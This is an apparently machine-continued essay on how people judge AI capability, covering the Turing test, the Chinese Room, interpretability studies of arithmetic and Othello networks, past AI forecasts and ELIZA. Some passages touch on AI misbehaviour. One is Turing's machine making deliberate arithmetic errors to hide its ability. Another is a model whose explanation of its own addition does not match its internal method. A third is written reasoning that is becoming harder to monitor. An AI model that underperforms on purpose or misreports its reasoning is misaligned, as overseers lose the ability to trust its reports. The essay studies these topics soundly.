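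Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that Turing never treated passing for human as logically sufficient for thought. The imitation game provides evidence, and that evidence is strongest for capability, since a machine that answers well through a long, unscripted examination can answer such questions. Inferring that the machine also understands is a further step, which depends on how closely it resembles a human student. Examiners trust oral exams partly because hardly any student could memorise enough to survive an hour of unexpected questions, but a machine can store far more.

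The game is a poor guide to what a machine cannot do. Turing raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine passes. A machine that fails may therefore still be highly capable. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and after about 30 seconds receives the answer 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would give it away. Such a machine's answers in the game would understate its ability at arithmetic.

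### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) attacked what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger.

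Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which characters to hand back when he receives others, and he identifies them all purely by shape. People outside the room treat what he hands back as answers to questions about a story. His argument runs as follows:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
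2. Someone who knows no Chinese could follow any such program by hand and give answers as good as a native speaker's.
3. That person would still not understand a word of Chinese.
4. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that the person lacks.
5. Running a program is therefore never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He also expects that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain would understand.

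Even if the Chinese Room argument is sound, it gives no reason to expect a computer to fail at any task, because it assumes that the room's answers are perfect. Searle remarks that his adding machine understands nothing either, and adding machines add very well. The argument therefore doesn't support people who cite it to predict that an AI system will make mistakes in a translation or a set of accounts. It may well matter for other questions, such as whether a system means what it says.

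The strongest reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) replied by calling the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr Jekyll, after the characters in Robert Louis Stevenson's story. Hyde understands no Chinese, but Jekyll does if he meets certain other conditions for understanding.

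McCarthy is right that a process can have abilities that the person running it lacks. A clerk who worked through a chess program by hand could beat a grandmaster without knowing the rules of chess. This shows that the memorising trick fails to refute the reply, but not that the reply is correct. Searle had already objected that his critics were assuming what they needed to prove. He also argued that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. Neither side has described an observation that would settle the matter.

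Other critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, or having it simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answers that the camera would just send more symbols into the room, and that a man could imitate the neurons by opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes. He accepts that the robot could move properly and the pipes could deliver correct answers, and again disputes only whether this success amounts to understanding.

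### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a vast team of programmers could, in principle, write down every hour-long conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. Block imagines a machine that stores the whole list. When an interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After the interrogator's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

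The machine could respond sensibly in any conversation of up to an hour, so it has the capacity that supposedly constitutes intelligence. But Block thinks it has no more intelligence than a toaster, because its programmers did all the thinking. If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Block's conclusion is about the concept of intelligence, and his machine can converse. It passes Harding and Sharadin's check for coincidence, since changing the question changes the answer appropriately. However, it can converse for only an hour, because that is all its list covers.

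The obvious reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. Suppose the interrogator chooses from only 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn and the conversation lasts 30 turns. There are then 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different series of remarks, which is about ten billion for every atom in the observable universe. Block answers that a definition of intelligence must correctly classify even machines that are merely conceivable. That is fair against anyone who offers a definition, but it does little to help someone forecast what a real system will do. Real systems have limited storage, so good answers to a wide enough range of unforeseen questions are evidence that the system is doing something other than looking them up. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed an argument along these lines in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). But small lookup tables exist, and a model can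 memorise the answers to a published set of questions, so the auditor's suspicion was reasonable for a ledger that closely resembled thousands of others.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument that does predict failures. They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, the link between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate. What speakers intend usually concerns something outside language, such as an actual coconut. They argue that a system trained only on form never encounters that link and so cannot learn meaning.

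In their illustration, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which has never seen either island, taps the cable. It becomes very good at predicting how one of them will reply, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can respond passably with vague praise. Then a bear attacks, and the islander, who has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, because it does not know what the words refer to.

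Bender and Koller gave a similar test to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and they argued that any model trained only on text would fail at this problem. That prediction was wrong. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models without training them further in arithmetic, and collected hundreds of problems, such as 226 − 68, that the models completed correctly.

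The best reply to the octopus argument is that text contains information about the world. People write about bears, sticks and what happened when someone used a stick against a bear, and a good enough predictor could reconstruct how these things are related. One objection is that relations among words don't determine which things in the world the words stand for. That may be correct about meaning, but the islander needs advice that works, and the relations may be enough for that. The octopus has also overheard only two people, while language models train on a vast amount of writing, including a good deal about bears. Many current systems also learn from images or from the results of running code. Bender and Koller limited their claim to training on form alone, so their argument doesn't settle what those systems can learn.

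### Mechanistic chauvinism

Suppose the cooperative's system reconciles every book it receives, and someone still denies that it can do accounts because no bookkeeper would work that way. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) call this mistake mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to assume that a model's solution lacks generality whenever it differs substantially from human strategy, even when the model performs as well as people or better. They distinguish it from auxiliary oversight, the habit of treating every failed test as proof of a missing ability.

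Millière and Rathkopf compare two machines that add. One contains a giant table of memorised sums and can't handle a sum that isn't in the table. The other has learned a general procedure that differs from the human one. They judge competence by how general and flexible the procedure is, not by how closely it resembles human thinking, so they count only the second machine as competent at addition.

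Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that people are the natural yardstick, since human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human writing. They accept people as a starting point for the search but not as the standard for what counts. If a definition of an ability includes facts about how people physically implement it, a computer will lack that ability by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

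The opposite worry is that a strange method may work on every case anyone has tried and then fail on a new one. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by carrying can add two twenty-digit numbers the same way on paper. Teachers know from long experience how well that method extends and what mistakes pupils make with it. Nobody has a comparable record for a method that a network has learned on its own. This is a good reason to test an unfamiliar method harder, particularly on unusual cases, but not to assume that it will fail.

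A strange method can also be completely general within its domain. On an ordinary clock, 9 plus 7 is 4. Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, using about 30% of the possible sums. Eventually it got the rest right too. When they examined the network, they found that it converted numbers into angles and combined them using trigonometry. Schools don't teach children to add this way. The method works for all 12,769 possible sums but is no use for anything else.

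### How language models add

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers that contain thousands of units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number known as its activation. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, then change some of them and see whether the answer changes. They need the second step because, as Millière and Rathkopf warn, a pattern found in a network can make no significant contribution to what the network does.

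Nikankin and colleagues used this approach on arithmetic. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, then replaced one component's activation with its value from an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. If the correct answer became much less likely, that component mattered. In Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In the later layers, which produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

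Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to different patterns in the numbers. Each adds a little to the score of 158, the correct answer, until that score is the highest. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons for each operation to such a rule. They conclude that the models combine what they call a "bag of heuristics" rather than running a single algorithm or recalling stored sums.

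The experiment covered problems with two numbers, and in Llama3-8B neither the numbers nor the answers could exceed 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues also located the relevant components using only problems that the model had answered correctly. The 96% therefore describes how the model reaches correct answers and doesn't measure how often it would reach them on new problems.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. They built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million "features", each of which responds to some pattern in the text, and traced how the features affected one another. They then tested their explanations by altering activity in the original model. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One roughly estimates that the sum is near 92. The other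 uses a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95.

This method works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, it gives 95, the closest number ending in 5. But a rough estimate and a last digit are not enough to add two twenty-digit numbers, because something would also have to work out the digits in between. A tester who knows the method therefore knows where to look for failures, which a high score on two-digit sums would not reveal. Failures on long sums might not matter much in practice, since an agent with a calculator in its harness would not need the method.

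The model's own explanation did not match how it had done the sum. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had reached 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, but learned to add in a different way. An observer who trusted the explanation would have credited the model with the school method and the reliability that comes with it.

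Other parts of the experiment show that the model had learned a piece of addition that it could use even where no sum was written out. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and previous periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was active again in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implied a publication year of 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A memorised list of sums in the form "36+59=" would not explain these results.

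The same team tested whether the model could reason in two steps. It correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When the team suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Some of the model's processing went directly from Dallas to Austin, but its answer also depended on an intermediate step that identified the state.

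Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They rightly describe the examples as existence proofs. The addition result shows that one model used this method in some contexts, but not that the model always adds this way or that newer models do.

People's definitions also affect how they interpret these findings. Someone who defines addition as carrying digits would say that neither model adds. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, each model can add insofar as its method generalizes to new sums, and only further testing can show how far it does.

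### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

A board game is a better test than arithmetic of the octopus's problem, which was how to learn about a world from messages alone. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a network on about 20 million randomly generated games. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the rules or any description of the board. The network's predicted next moves were almost always legal.

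To check whether the network had simply memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It still almost always predicted legal moves in those games. They also trained a small program, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% for a network with random weights. When they altered the activations so that the probe read a disc as belonging to the other player, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

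This is good evidence that a network trained only on sequences can form an internal record of the situation they come from. It counts against the strongest version of the octopus argument, according to which this is impossible. Bender and Koller could answer that the record represents a board only to researchers who already know what Othello is. That answer defends their view of meaning, but it gives no reason to expect the network to play an illegal move.

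Later critics questioned how good the record was. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), a report by interpretability researchers, found that the network updated its board using many narrow rules, each for a particular move and the state of a few nearby squares. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), devised tests of whether a network treats different move sequences alike when they lead to the same position. A network trained on random Othello games did very well, while one trained on championship games did badly, although both nearly always predicted legal moves. Strong players reach only a small share of the possible positions, which may explain the difference.

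Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. These networks gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by their answers contained roads that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 67%. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), members of the same group retrained Othello networks to report the whole board. When the networks got the board wrong, their version often allowed the same next moves as the real one. They seemed to have kept the information they needed to predict moves and lost some of the other information about the board.

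These networks are tiny by current standards, and each operates in a closed world with fixed rules, so we can't infer from them whether a large language model has an accurate internal picture of medicine or bookkeeping. But they do suggest how to test for one. A tester can change the situation without changing the task, as the street closures did, and see whether the model still performs well. This doesn't require access to the model's internals.

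### The state of the method in late 2026

Researchers have become less confident that they can fully reverse-engineer a large model. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how methods that worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models, and how different teams reported different results for the same system. A feature that researchers labelled "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Such mislabelling can lead to overattribution, because a precise name makes the network's concept seem more precise than it is.

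In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards solving specific problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now gives more weight to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

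Part of the reason is that models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's false account of how it added 36 and 59 was a small early example of the trouble with relying on what models write about themselves. As written reasoning becomes less informative, people have more need to look inside a model to learn how it reached an answer.

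The tools for doing this are improving. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) described a better version of a technique that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. They called the work preliminary, but in their tests the new version was more reliable than earlier ones at revealing the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases monitors of its deployed models on tools that translate internal activity into text, though these are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

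Some researchers still pursue the larger goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. In an older image-recognition network, researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata reports that with ordinary design improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret. He offers his argument as a working hypothesis. Even if it holds for the largest language models, interpreting individual neurons would not by itself explain how millions of them combine to perform a task such as reconciling a ledger.

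## The record of past verdicts and forecasts

The treasurer and the auditor each made a prediction that could be tested on the budget and the old books. People have been making predictions about AI since the 1950s, and enough time has passed to check many of them. Early AI scientists often expected broadly intelligent machines decades too soon. Since 2021, forecasters have more often expected scores on particular tests, especially in mathematics, to rise more slowly than they did.

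### Famous overestimates

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple neural network that adds up weighted signals and learns by adjusting the weights. Rosenblatt (1958) called it a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind", and promised that it would identify its surroundings without human training or control. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks of this kind had serious limits. Funding for neural-network research soon almost disappeared, according to the histories that Muehlhauser (2016) collected for the Open Philanthropy Project in a study of past AI forecasts. Rosenblatt had overrated the perceptron, but those who then gave up on neural networks misjudged them too, since today's language models are neural networks.

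The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the remark to 1965, and Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Simon was wrong on either date. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. That qualifies the forecast about employment more than the one about capability, because people can keep a comparative advantage in work that a machine could do better, as long as the machine's advantage is greater in other work.

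In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A decade later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Their continued employment does not directly measure how well AI reads scans, because radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Hinton's forecast about AI could come true without justifying his advice to stop training them.

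These predictions are famous partly because they were so wrong, so they can't show how wrong experts usually were. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists that Muehlhauser cites, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Some well-known quotations may not be genuine. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Muehlhauser also examined a collection of 65 published forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups of people, which makes it a poor sample of expert opinion.

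### What people inferred from chess

Many early AI researchers believed that working out how to play great chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took forty years, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, which RealClearHistory accepts was true at the time. Two years later, a program called Mac Hack beat him. His statement described existing programs, but people often retell it as a failed prediction, and he became famous for underestimating chess programs. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's original report and judged its criticisms of 1960s AI largely correct. The trouble was partly Dreyfus's loose wording. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer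 programmed with the methods of the day, and a reader who took him literally would have underrated later machines.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a clearer error. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and want to discuss poetry instead. Deep Blue beat the world champion and could do almost nothing else. The early optimists had also assumed that a machine great at chess would have general intelligence, and they expected general intelligence soon because they thought great chess was within reach. Hofstadter drew the opposite conclusion, that great chess programs were far off, because he thought general intelligence was.

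### The AI effect

After computers mastered chess, many people stopped regarding it as a sign of intelligence. This is an example of the AI effect, in which a task stops counting as evidence of intelligence once a machine can do it. Turing suggested a cause in the 1940s, in a passage that Kurzweil quotes. People who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour, Turing wrote, feel "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two observers can therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them has worked out its rules. Psychologists have since looked for the effect in the laboratory, but such experiments can't show whether people in the historical cases were right to change their minds.

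Researchers had valued chess as a sign of broader ability, but Deep Blue played it superbly without that ability. People who then stopped using chess as a test of general intelligence were largely correcting a bad test. However, any critic who had said that computers would never play great chess should still have admitted the error.

Suppose the auditor in the invented case predicts that the system will fail on the handwritten books because it only copies, and the system then reads 28 of the 30 correctly. If the auditor replies that reading old books never required intelligence, that is evasion, because it protects the copying theory from a failed prediction. If the auditor instead discovers that transcripts of the books were in the system's training data, asking for a new test is reasonable, because the discovery reveals a problem with the test that would matter whatever the result.

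Enthusiasts can also loosen a definition until a current system meets it. Setting a pass mark in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks, makes it harder to shift the definition in either direction. But the test may still be a poor one, as chess was for intelligence, even though it had a clear pass mark decades before Deep Blue.

### Old failures and newer systems

People also underrate current AI by citing the failures of systems it has replaced. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2022) describes this habit among researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading sentences to the passages in a reading test. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the altered one. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet-Base, scored 69 on the altered test. Researchers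 still kept citing the 2017 result, often without mentioning which systems had failed. One award-winning paper from 2020 used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

Some of the delay is hard to avoid, because careful analysis takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from a major 2021 conference that analysed language models. None of them covered a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one commonsense test, whereas a later model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. Developers usually check that each new model can repeat old successes, but researchers are much less likely to retest old failures. Someone who surveys the literature may therefore find recent successes alongside failures that are several years old, and conclude that the successes aren't real.

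Bowman found a related problem in how researchers cite Bender and Koller, who used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. Bowman accepts the argument under some definitions of "meaning", but points out that it doesn't imply anything about how well a model will do on text-only tasks. Some papers cited it as though it did. One used it to justify a new training technique, even though the improved model would still learn only from text.

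Bowman argues that underclaiming does two kinds of harm. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who insist the system doesn't understand language, so it may also ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Underclaiming also leaves people less prepared for more capable systems. Both arguments are plausible, though Bowman doesn't measure either harm, and the hand-picked citations can't show whether underclaiming is more common than hype. Bowman agrees that hype is a serious problem and cites a 2018 paper that greatly overstated its case by claiming human-level machine translation.

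Bowman thinks researchers underclaim mostly because they are overcorrecting for hype. Readers of a draft suggested a more ordinary reason, that academics want earlier methods to look bad so that their own look better. One pointed out that it would be strange to fight hype by saying that language systems can't do something, and then present a new system that can. Another cited Delphi, a system for moral judgements, which scored 91% where GPT-3 scored 52%. With some basic work on the prompt and a few examples, GPT-3 scored about 84%. Other errors may come from carelessness, such as copying an old description of the "state of the art" into a review.

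Bowman conceded that the original explanation was too charitable in some cases. The readers' account fits the examples better, and it also explains some hype, since a researcher with reason to disparage a rival method also has reason to oversell a new one. Either way, it would help to adopt Bowman's proposed rule that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

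### Forecasts with numbers attached

Few of the famous predictions came with a probability, which makes them hard to score. Recent forecasters have been more precise. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by the end of June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the actual score was 50.3%, a level the forecasters had not expected until 2025.

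The forecasters also predicted 57.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and the actual score was 68%. They had considered both this and the MATH result very unlikely. Chance made the MATH forecast look worse, because the 50.3% result came out on the last possible day. But the forecasters don't seem to have been careless. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to a forecasting group with a good record for a separate prediction about 2026, and the 2022 score was already at around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

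The forecasts may have been too low partly because the 6.9% was a poor starting point. One reader of Steinhardt's article recalled that, when the forecasters made their predictions, researchers had published results for only two models and had not let the models write out their reasoning or compare several attempts. Forecasters who treated 6.9% as a measure of the technology would have missed how far the score could rise with better methods. On a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures, however, progress was somewhat slower than predicted.

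Forecasters can learn from such errors. In July 2022 Steinhardt made new predictions for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of that forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. Two results are too few to establish skill, but they show that the forecasts no longer badly underestimated progress.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of prediction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI questions, the superforecasters gave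 what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave it 24.6%. All four questions depended on the rapid improvement of language models, so they shouldn't count as four separate mistakes.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Their low forecasts for AI therefore can't have come from general pessimism about technology.

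By 2025, people who followed AI closely were forecasting benchmark scores quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts from an AI Digest survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
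| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because a new model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. The forecasters did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They expected little more than half the revenue the companies reached, and about three times as much public concern as there turned out to be. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from for these.

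The researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten forecasts about practical tasks in January 2026 and scored them that August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Cotra had given AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's mathematical olympiad, and in July several systems got perfect scores. Cotra had given a 20% chance that AI would organise a wedding for 100 guests by the end of the year, which still looked far off in August. AI seemed to be reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had expected.

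That estimate probably overstates progress on everyday work. Cotra had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at such tasks. Some outcomes were also hard to score. Two AI models that Cotra used for help gave different answers on whether an AI had already organised a children's birthday party somewhere. AI agents had proved new theorems, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough for a paper in a top journal. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, and counted that forecast as beaten "in spirit".

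### How the wording of a milestone affects its date

Forecasts of broad intelligence are harder to score than forecasts of test results, because people first have to agree on what would count as broad intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Here AGI means a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the definition covers every such occupation, a single difficult one could delay the date by years.

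The headline date also assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100. Someone who held both median views would give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and would reach 50% some years later. The question is also about when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, so a long argument over the definition could delay the date even if the technology arrived on time.

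A footnote in the same article describes the milestone differently, as a system that outperforms the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system better than the best people at nearly everything but unable to do two occupations could meet only the footnote's definition, while one slightly better than the 90th percentile everywhere could meet only the other.

The same experts gave a much earlier date for a narrower milestone. They expected that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. They also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would reach that success rate on tasks of up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In an earlier report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave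 a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came ten months after that report.

Other groups have chosen milestones that are even narrower or that depend on someone's judgement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That could happen long before AI outperforms professionals in every office job. One question in the 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, but the answer will depend partly on Bostrom's definition of AGI.

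A survey can also be misread when it asks people to predict other people's opinions. Someone who is certain that 60% of a panel will later call progress "moderate" would answer 60%, which is different from thinking there is a 60% chance of moderate progress. After critics objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported a question of this kind in its panel's first results, the institute revised both the report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

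Wording doesn't explain every difference between dates. Half of the people in the AI Digest's survey expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. That is a harder standard than the panel's definition of AGI, yet their date was 20 years earlier than the panel's. The AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were probably more likely than most people to expect rapid progress.

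In August 2026, Anthropic compared its staff's expectations of AI with the public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. The staff may know more about what is coming, but they chose to work at an AI company and have a stake in its success.

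A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that the 1,334 staff and 10,980 members of the public had similar views of what AI could already do. Their definitions of intelligence are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap in their expectations of AI progress. They differed more in their experience of using AI. Among people who used it at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

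## Experiments on how people judge AI

Anthropic's survey recorded what its staff and the public believed about AI, but could not show whether either group was right. Experimenters can sometimes find out whether people's beliefs are right by asking them to judge a system's answers and comparing their judgements with an answer key. The worry that conversational programs impress people too easily dates from the 1960s, long before language models.

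### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation. As Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966), the program looked for keywords in a sentence, split the sentence around them and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could find "you" and "me", drop the opening words and print "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

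The best-known script for Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, and credited it with knowledge and insight that they had supplied themselves. It was very hard to convince some of them that the program was not human. Freire and colleagues define the "ELIZA effect" as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify.

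The evidence that ELIZA fooled people was anecdotal. Weizenbaum suggested making its replies gradually worse to see how bad they had to get before people stopped believing in it, but according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of the program, he never used ELIZA for such research. So nobody knows what share of its first users it fooled, or for how long.

Like Turing, Weizenbaum thought that people stop seeing intelligence in a machine once they can explain it. He wrote that they move the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. This reaction was right for ELIZA, whose rules could not support the abilities people imagined. But it also leads people to underrate mechanisms that are easy to understand and do work, such as the small network that used trigonometry to do modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock.

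The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claim that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. That is a fair worry about whether a model has feelings or understanding, but a long run of good answers, which ELIZA could never give, is still evidence of what a model can do.

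### A Turing test with ELIZA as a contestant

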